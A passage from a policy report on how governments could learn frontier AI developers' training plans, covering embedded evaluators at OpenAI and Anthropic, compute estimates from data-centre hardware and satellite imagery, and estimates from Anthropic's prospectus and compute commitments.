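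| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Computing, devices and workspace, but no fee | OpenAI | Yes, if it meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The newer arrangements are far larger than the summer's. Six people working full time for four months would put in about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for three people over six days.

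OpenAI's terms with its other two assessors are less settled. OpenAI says it intends to have METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that its own tests missed, and it has preliminarily agreed to another review of its monitoring. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. A public body could learn from Goodfire's publications but shouldn't treat them as an independent review.

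### The argument over "employee-like access"

Several AI safety researchers immediately said that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

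The approved list may leave out the employees who would be most useful. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee who knows about a problem is most useful to an evaluator who doesn't, but that evaluator would have no reason to ask for the employee by name. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

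OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, describes the access as deep and says it covers the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

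Both sides can be right about the facts, since access can be deep but limited to a few things. The critics have the better case about the promise. Transluce, which negotiated the terms and has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz is glad that the assessments are happening, since no one forced OpenAI to hold them, but agrees that they don't meet the commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord, which is much easier to satisfy, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

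Three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement he called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase that it will build on. The dismissals are not evidence about the company's motives either way. Korbak's view that outside investigators need an employee's access carries some weight, however, because he has seen from inside the company what they need.

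### What Charnock and colleagues recommend

Charnock and colleagues finished their paper after the September pledges but before the companies had agreed on most of these terms. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what they publish, and whom they tell if something is seriously wrong.

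Their answers go well beyond the November agreements. They want assessments to run continuously, because developers constantly change their models, tools and permissions. Until that is possible, they would accept periodic reviews with extra visits after incidents. They say evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should give the evaluator. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI doesn't have to agree.

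They also recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction was material to the conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and as the practice matured, the worst would go to a government body.

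Developers object that an evaluator in their offices will overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage this. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems, and some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An evaluator subject to a similar waiting period might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be able to move straight to a competitor.

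The legal risk is harder to remove. A company that invites evaluators creates a written record of its own failings, and a court can order it to hand that record over. Capital One, an American bank, was ordered to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that, while assessments are voluntary, this risk could punish companies that invite scrutiny and shield those that don't. They suggest confidentiality agreements and protective orders but conclude that developers will largely have to bear the risk. The case for compulsory assessments seems stronger here than they allow, because only a rule covering every developer would remove the advantage of declining them.

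The paper focuses on monitoring internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment, rather than on companies' future plans. However, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could later check whether companies are keeping their commitments about the pace of development. An evaluator could hardly do that without seeing the training schedule.

### Whether an evaluator would see a plan

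METR's team at Anthropic is the most likely to see an unpublished plan. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets that it won't publish. But Anthropic's announced list of what METR may not see does not include compute budgets or training dates, and people who assess a company's risks need to know when its next model is coming. METR's staff had been in place for at least 11 days when the prospectus of 26 October disclosed the delay to Anthropic's next training run, so they may well have known of the delay before investors did.

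The evaluators would have had little reason to report the start date. Their job is to judge risks, incidents and practices, and binding agreements cover what they learn. The date could also be inside information, so an evaluator who passed it on might face more trouble than an employee who lost a laptop.

The agreements at OpenAI do not focus on the company's plans. Apollo works on particular models and periods, and Transluce reviews existing tests. METR would get a close view of one very large run, but might not be able to work out how much computation it used. A model performs roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter (a parameter it uses for that token) for each token it generates. Suppose METR learned that the run had produced 100 million attempts at tasks, averaging 50,000 tokens each, or 5 trillion tokens in all. A model with 200 billion active parameters would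 need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model with 400 billion would need twice as much. Evaluators who are not allowed to know a model's architecture, as at Anthropic, could be wrong by a factor of two or more even if they knew the exact number of tokens.

An evaluator who visited several developers could at least compare them. METR has done this on a small scale for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. One safeguard under discussion in October would protect trade secrets by preventing people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But nobody could then see that two developers were planning very large runs for the same month.

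### Where the findings go

Under these terms, as the evaluators and companies describe them, no public body receives the full findings. OpenAI received the 61-page report on its monitoring. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company, and it has no obligations to officials. CAISI, the British institute and the EU AI Office can read what the evaluators publish when everyone else can. In Transluce's case, that will not include anything about models that OpenAI keeps internal.

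Officials could demand the full report on the monitoring pilot. They can already learn from the public summary that the report exists, who wrote it and which weeks it covers, which is more than investigators usually know when they issue a subpoena. California's attorney general could ask for it in his lawsuit against OpenAI. If officials made such demands often, though, evaluators might put less in writing and companies might stop inviting them.

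A better arrangement would make a public body a party to the agreement from the start. Apollo Research argues that an independent third party could review sensitive details of a developer's training and report only its conclusion. The same method would work for plans. An embedded evaluator could check the developer's schedule and chip allocations, then tell CAISI only that the next large run would probably start within six months and use between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would have to agree to this. So far, developers have agreed to let evaluators check how safely they are working, but not what they intend to build.

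## Estimating compute from chips, power and buildings

Even if a developer keeps its training schedule from evaluators, it needs a great many chips to train a frontier model, and the buildings that house them may use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can see these buildings and already estimate their computing capacity. A public body could do the same without the developer's consent and use its estimates to check what the developer reports.

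### Two ways to count a training run

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × H × U × L

C is the training compute in FLOP and N is the number of chips. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, which manufacturers publish. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. It is below 1 because chips lose time to breakdowns and to waiting for data from one another. L is the length of the run in seconds.

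The architecture method starts from the model instead:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training, counting repeats. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, P should count only the parameters used for each token. If a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 200 billion for each token, an estimate from the larger number would be ten times too high.

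Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The hardware method gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 per cent more, assuming the chips averaged 40 per cent of their peak speed, which is about the utilisation Meta reported.

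The methods agree this well only because Meta supplied the inputs. Developers of the most capable models now rarely publish P or D, and they may not have chosen them before a run starts. Hardware is therefore the better starting point for estimating a plan.

Epoch AI, a research institute, has used both methods to estimate the training compute of hundreds of released models. It gives a confidence rating for each estimate, ranging from within a factor of about 3 for well-documented models to within a factor of about 30 for speculative ones. The compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A public body could use that rate to set a baseline for a developer's next run, but it would have to update the baseline often, because at that rate a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of 2.2.

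### How the EU counts

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, and lets providers choose between them. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

A provider's estimate should be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If it reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true amount could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the top of that range exceeds the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission allows this much error partly because providers may have to estimate before training is complete. It expects them to write down their assumptions, which would be more useful to an official estimator than the total.

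The assumption about utilisation alone can use up the whole margin. In its worked examples for small models, the Commission assumes chips run at 50 per cent of peak speed. The same assumption would put Llama 3.1 405B at 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate from the model's architecture is 31 per cent below that.

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, not just pretraining. If a provider has a model write 100 practice problems and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

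When a smaller model is trained on a larger "parent" model's outputs, which is called distillation, the European Commission also lets providers leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's compute total. If a developer trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, kept it for internal use, and distilled it into a product with another 10²⁵, the product's total would not include the 10²⁷. The larger model would need its own notification, if the Act covers internal models.

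An outsider's measurement of a data centre covers all of this work together, including the experiments and tests that the EU's total leaves out, so the two figures can differ even if both are correct. To compare them, an official has to know how much of the company's computing goes to each kind of work.

### From a satellite image to a number of chips

Epoch AI also publishes the most detailed free estimates of AI data centres. By late November 2026, it had estimated a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) across 99 sites. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting.

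Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers work from a picture of a building to an estimate of its computing capacity. They find sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and cleared land in satellite images. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a large AI data centre usually has rows of cooling units around it or on its roof. The researchers identify the type of unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate cooling capacity with a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two divisions then lead to the number of chips:

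IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. The researchers infer which chips are inside from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. They then multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed and convert the result to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's performance.

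Permit applications and grid connection requests add evidence about planned data centres. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may give the number of buildings and the capacity of each generator. A grid connection request covers the whole site's demand, including cooling. A site that requests 1,000 megawatts (MW) would have about 833 MW for IT equipment if its total demand is 1.2 times its IT power, or about 714 MW if it is 1.4 times. Epoch's default ratio is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

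Epoch says that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For an estimate of 500 MW, the true value would usually be between 357 and 700 MW. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, however, so it may be less accurate at unfamiliar sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

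Misjudging the type of chip can cause a larger error than misjudging the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for 6 November lists a revision for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The site's estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but its estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch had changed its view of which chips were there. A week earlier, Epoch had cut the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39 per cent when it named Meta as the probable owner of the chips and revised the types it expected.

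Other analysts' results can differ from Epoch's. Epoch found that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An official could therefore obtain both sets of figures but fully explain only Epoch's to a sceptical legislator.

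### What Colossus 2 could train

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. For most of the summer and autumn of 2026, Epoch put the site's IT power at 946 MW. To estimate the largest run it could support, suppose that each H100-equivalent needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW) and has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and that the whole site trains one model for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

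- 946,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW is about 676,000 H100-equivalents.
- At 40 per cent of peak speed, together they perform about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
- Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would use about 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Every one of these inputs is uncertain, and changing one at a time shows which matter most.

| Change from the base case | Training compute (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
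| IT power lower or higher by a factor of 1.4 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Utilisation of 30% or 50% | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Run of 60 or 120 days | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent | 3.5 |
| Peak speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 4.2 |
| One quarter of the site | 0.5 |

The figure of 1.4 kW is about right for an H100 and its share of the equipment, but Colossus 2 uses newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 1.112 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW, or 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. This makes 3.5 × 10²⁷ a better central estimate than 2.1 × 10²⁷.

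The higher peak speed comes from the number format. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit ones. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, and the EU counts operations the same at any precision. Developers could therefore nearly double their reported compute on the same chips by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

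If every assumption in the table were wrong in the same direction, the run could use anywhere from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a range of more than 80 to 1, but this is very unlikely. If the estimator knows the chips, the number format and that the whole site is working on the run, three sources of error remain. If these errors are independent and each range in the table covers 80 per cent of cases, the top of the combined 80 per cent range is about three times the bottom, or roughly 1.1 × 10²⁷ to 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the base case.

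A threefold range is far less precise than CBO's revenue projection for 2025, which was 1.4 per cent out, but it is narrow enough for some decisions. Even in the base case, the site would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over four days. An official can therefore be confident that any serious run there would exceed the threshold, and can focus on finding out whether one is coming.

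A public body can infer much less about the model from the estimate. With 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer could train a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 350 trillion tokens, or one with 5 trillion parameters on 70 trillion tokens.

### Comparing the estimates with SpaceX's figures

SpaceX disclosed details of Colossus 2 in the registration statement for its 2026 share sale, which let outsiders check their estimates. Epoch AI quotes the filing as listing about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster, and takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers.

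A satellite image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers at the site, enough to support about 200 MW. If each chip accounts for about 2.2 kW of IT power, as the filing's figures imply, an outsider could have estimated 92,000 chips from that image. That is 16 per cent below the number SpaceX later disclosed. But the test was not blind, because Musk had already posted about the site on X.

The filing also described a second cluster of 220 MW and an expansion of more than 400 MW, which brings the total to about 830 MW. Adding Epoch's standard 14 per cent for other IT equipment gives 946 MW. Epoch's calculations from the cooling equipment gave about 850 MW in June 2026, and those from the gas turbines about 900 MW. Both are within about 10 per cent of the figure based on the filing.

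The 946 MW figure therefore comes largely from the company, and outsiders have corroborated it. They added the timing, using satellite images that showed SpaceX had installed enough cooling and power for the expansion by June. A public body could check a developer's confidential report in the same way. Satellite images would have been much less useful for estimating the number of chips without a company figure to start from.

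Company disclosures also need checking. A count of 110,000 GB200s could mean 220,000 processors, because Nvidia's name "GB200" can refer to a package of two. The power figure of 210 MW shows that the count is of single processors, since it works out to 1.9 kW each, about what one processor and its share of a server need. The filing's three phases add up to at least 440,000 processors, but Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that the site has roughly 550,000.

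Epoch AI used a satellite image to estimate that seven cooling towers on one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, had a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the data centre gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW. The close match supports the first step of the method, estimating cooling capacity from images, but does not test the later steps from cooling capacity to chips.

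Forecasts of a site's growth can also be good. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, forecast that Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. A year later, Epoch AI estimated 1.475 million, at 1,246 MW. Both figures are Epoch AI's own, so the comparison shows that its forecast was consistent with its later observations, but not that either figure was exactly right.

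### What official records could add

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a monthly list of American power generators with at least 1 MW of capacity, including the location, owner, fuel and expected starting date of planned ones. A large new gas plant beside a data centre is good evidence of a planned expansion, perhaps a year or more ahead. However, the EIA's survey has covered plants connected to the grid, so generators that serve only an off-grid data centre may not appear.

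Grid records have a similar gap. Cleanview reported in 2026 that Colossus 2 had no utility power and ran on its own generators, so anyone who looked only for grid connections would have missed one of the largest AI data centres in the world. An official who added up requests for grid power would also count some projects more than once, because developers often ask several utilities for power before they choose a site.

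A compulsory survey of data centres would measure electricity use directly. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) began an emergency survey of cryptocurrency mines, which, like data centres, house large numbers of computers. A mining company and a trade group sued in Texas, and within weeks the EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was mainly about the emergency procedure, so a survey of AI data centres might well succeed if the EIA first went through the normal notice-and-comment process.

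The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their capacity and energy use every year, and the Commission keeps the reports in a database. The threshold is low enough to include any site that could train a frontier model. But most of the largest sites are in the United States, so the Commission has good data mainly on places where frontier developers do little training.

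Records of chip sales would remove the most troublesome guess. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that American chipmakers track their customers and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, use the information to maintain a registry of AI chips. It also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require AI chips to have a way of verifying their location.

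Both proposals aim mainly to keep chips away from foreign rivals and smugglers. They would also help an estimator, because a registry would show the number and type of chips each buyer holds, and location checks could help match those chips to buildings. The estimator would then know N and H in the formula and have to guess only utilisation and the length of the run. If chipmakers reported orders as well as deliveries, BIS could also see large orders months before the chips were in use.

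However, the registry would list the chips' buyer, which is often not the company that trains the model. According to Fist and colleagues, the White House has asserted that the Chinese developer Moonshot used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Officials would need the cloud company's records to connect those chips with Moonshot.

### Whose chips, and for what purpose

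Renting is just as common among American developers. Anthropic uses Amazon's site at New Carlisle and another at Lake Mariner, in New York State. Epoch also lists it as one of three users of Colossus 2, along with SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. By November, Epoch's estimates for New Carlisle and Lake Mariner totaled about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic's total across the three sites would range from that figure, if it used none of Colossus 2, to about 2.6 million, if it used all of it.

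The true share must lie somewhere in between, and an aerial photograph cannot narrow it down. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, which suggests a large share. At other sites, outsiders are not sure who the user is. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* marks even Google DeepMind's use of a Google data centre as speculative.

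The estimates miss some capacity altogether. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78 per cent. Sites below 100 MW are the hardest to find, and a developer that rented space at ten of them could have a lot of compute without appearing in any ranking. It would probably prefer one large site for pretraining, because chips that are far apart exchange data slowly, but it could spread experiments and much of its reinforcement learning across many sites.

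Even a complete list of sites and tenants would give only an upper limit on what a developer could train. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a facility may not run at full capacity or be used for a single training run. Average electricity use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, and a steady load does not show what the chips are doing.

Officials could learn more from measurements inside the building. Fist and colleagues think records of power use, chip activity and temperature may make it easy to distinguish pretraining from inference or reinforcement learning, as long as the operator isn't trying to disguise the work. But officials would need the operator's cooperation or a legal power to obtain those records, and the records would cover work that had already begun.

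A data center can also end up being used by a competitor of the company that built it. Workers began to clear land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and its first cluster was running less than eight months later. In June 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of Musk's company, began to use the site. An outsider who followed the construction could have estimated the chips perfectly and still reasonably, but wrongly, assumed that they would all be used for the next models from Musk's company.

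Anthropic's delay shows that buildings may reveal little about when a training run will start. On 19 October 2026, Epoch raised its estimate of IT power at New Carlisle from 910 to 1,037 MW. A week later Anthropic's prospectus disclosed the delay to its next training run, and five days after that Epoch raised its estimate for Lake Mariner from 42 to 210 MW. Anyone watching only the buildings would have seen Anthropic's capacity growing quickly and might have concluded that a large run was about to start.

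## Estimating cost from company accounts and contracts

An outsider can count a data centre's cooling units in a satellite image but cannot see what a tenant pays for the chips inside. A company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, which show what it spent on compute and much of what it has promised to buy. Anthropic first published such figures in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and added to them in amendments on 2 and 10 November.

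### What securities law brings into the open

American law requires a prospectus to contain what a reasonable investor would consider important, including audited accounts, large commitments and the main risks to the business. Investors can sue over false statements, so the figures deserve more trust than those in a press release. However, because the test is importance to investors, a company may have to disclose that it has delayed its next model by more than a month, but probably not how many FLOP the training will take. It may also have to attach its most important contracts, but it can redact terms that are not material and that it normally keeps private, probably including the hourly price of using a chip.

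The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public body that reviews prospectuses, saw a draft much earlier. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted one in confidence. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the SEC requires a company to publish its prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the round of sales meetings with investors. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and set a price range 15 days later.

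The SEC therefore had a draft for almost five months before investors did. Its staff check whether a company is being honest with investors, so they have no reason to estimate its next training run. But CBO could have used its right to agency data to request the draft in June. Reuters published figures from the draft on 29 September.

### The compute bill for the first half of 2026

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.33 billion a year earlier. It recorded $2.38 billion as the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the rest by subtraction:

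$8.95 billion − $2.38 billion − $0.64 billion = $5.93 billion

The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about 66 per cent of the bill, for training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. If free access had cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion, only 11 per cent more. The accounts therefore give a fairly good figure for these three uses together, but not for each one separately.

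An estimator also has to check whether cost figures match their labels. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion as the half-year's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That is more than the whole compute bill, so it presumably includes other costs, such as researchers' pay. An official who used it as a compute figure would start with an estimate more than 60 per cent too high.

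Spending then rose quickly. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, so the company must have spent about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. It spent $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

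Much of the third-quarter increase in Anthropic's costs may have come from customer demand and higher prices rather than from training. Customers wanted more than the company's contracted capacity could supply, and it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Someone looking for a large training run could therefore mistakenly place it in that quarter.

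### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its contracts show its plans earlier than its accounts do. But it left the total of its commitments blank in the October prospectus, and journalists had to add up the deals.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares the two best-known figures. Reuters, working from the confidential draft, had reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or would owe regardless of use. MarketWatch counted up to $807 billion. The lowest published figure was Bloomberg's $417 billion, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes as commitments made since the end of 2025. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion on 31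 December 2025, so Forlini cannot be right that it signed all of this on that date.

| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hindustan Times, from Bloomberg | Agreements since the end of 2025, lasting one to 20 years |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud deals with six named companies |
| At least $518 billion | IBTimes UK, from Reuters | Expected spending over a decade, from the earlier draft |
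| $542–567 billion | Forlini | The $417 billion, plus Google-designed chips with no fixed price |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Nine named deals, including leased chips and deals with no fixed price |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, on 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases with fixed amounts |

The estimates differ mostly because readers counted different things as commitments. The $807 billion estimate adds three items to Kahn's $475 billion: about $161 billion for chips leased through Broadcom, up to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, and about $20 billion for chips from AMD. Some of the amounts are minimums and others are maximums. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion, whereas it may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, and either side can end the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Reuters' figure differs because Anthropic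 kept signing deals during the summer.

The true total, $895.4 billion, was higher than any of the outside figures. It leaves out the Google-designed chips due from 2028 and the AMD deal, because neither has a fixed dollar amount. Without them, the highest outside count falls to $637 billion, so roughly $250 billion of the true total came from commitments that careful readers had not found among the named deals. Some of this may belong to Anthropic Direct, a new programme in which partners secure and run data centres and Anthropic leases the equipment.

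On 10 November Anthropic raised the total of its compute commitments to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due by 2045.

Even the published total does not show how much Anthropic will spend. About $213.8 billion of the earlier total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining firm commitments come to about $680 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a Barron's article, counts another $150 billion to $175 billion in deals without fixed amounts, which would bring the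 total to nearly $1.1 trillion.

The $70.7 billion is the most relevant figure for a training run in the next year. Anthropic's third-quarter spending is equivalent to about $39 billion a year, so its existing commitments alone suggest that its compute bill will nearly double, though payments and accounting expenses do not always fall in the same period. The bill could well be higher. EconoTimes reports that Amodei has described planning capacity for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so the company would have to buy more if demand were average.

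Suppliers sometimes give capacity in physical units. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, understood from Broadcom's September conference call that Anthropic's demand would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. An estimator can convert gigawatts into a number of chips without knowing the chips' price. The 10 GW may or may not include the 5 GW from 2027.

### From dollars to a training run

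To convert spending into training compute, an estimator first divides the spending by the hourly price of one H100-equivalent to get the number of hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the hardware formula gives 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each hour. The estimator then decides what share of that compute went to one final training run, the run that produced the finished model. The rest went to experiments, abandoned models, smaller models and the staff's own use of Claude.

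If Anthropic paid $2.50 an hour, its $5.93 billion would have bought about 2.4 billion hours, or 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One final run that used a quarter of that would have taken about 8.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Price per H100-equivalent hour | 10% to the final run | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 5.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| $2.50 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
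| $4.00 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |

The highest figure is about 13 times the lowest because the assumed price varies by a factor of 2.7 and the assumed share by a factor of 5. Anthropic has published neither number. Its average price is hard to guess because it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD in undisclosed proportions, under contracts signed at different times. Even at the highest price, the run would fall below the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if it used less than 5 per cent of the compute.

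OpenAI's spending offers some guidance on the share. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, most of it on experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. If Anthropic in 2026 resembles OpenAI in 2024, the left side of the table is more likely than the right. The two may differ, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and an estimator has to decide whether to count that as part of the final run.

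Physical evidence also counts against the largest figure. Anthropic would have needed about 915,000 H100-equivalents running continuously to use half the compute, at $1.50 an hour, in a single 90-day run. Epoch estimated that the company's sites at New Carlisle and Lake Mariner together had 1.1 million in November, after months of growth.

The same kind of check can narrow the range of plausible prices. At full delivery, expected in December, Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. At $1.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would rent 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for Colossus 2. At $4, it would rent about 1.1 million. $1.50 looks too low for this supplier, even though the deals also cover SpaceX's older Colossus site and SpaceX may be adding chips. An official could estimate the price better with both the contract and the satellite estimate than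 with either alone.

An estimator could also apply this calculation to money not yet spent. For a run in the year to September 2027, they could start from the $70.7 billion due in that period and assume that 66 per cent again goes to training, research and internal use. With the other assumptions unchanged, the run would use between 1.7 × 10²⁷ and 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This estimate is weaker than the one for early 2026 because the 66 per cent share could easily change. If demand continues to exceed supply, Anthropic may serve customers with chips it had meant to use for research.

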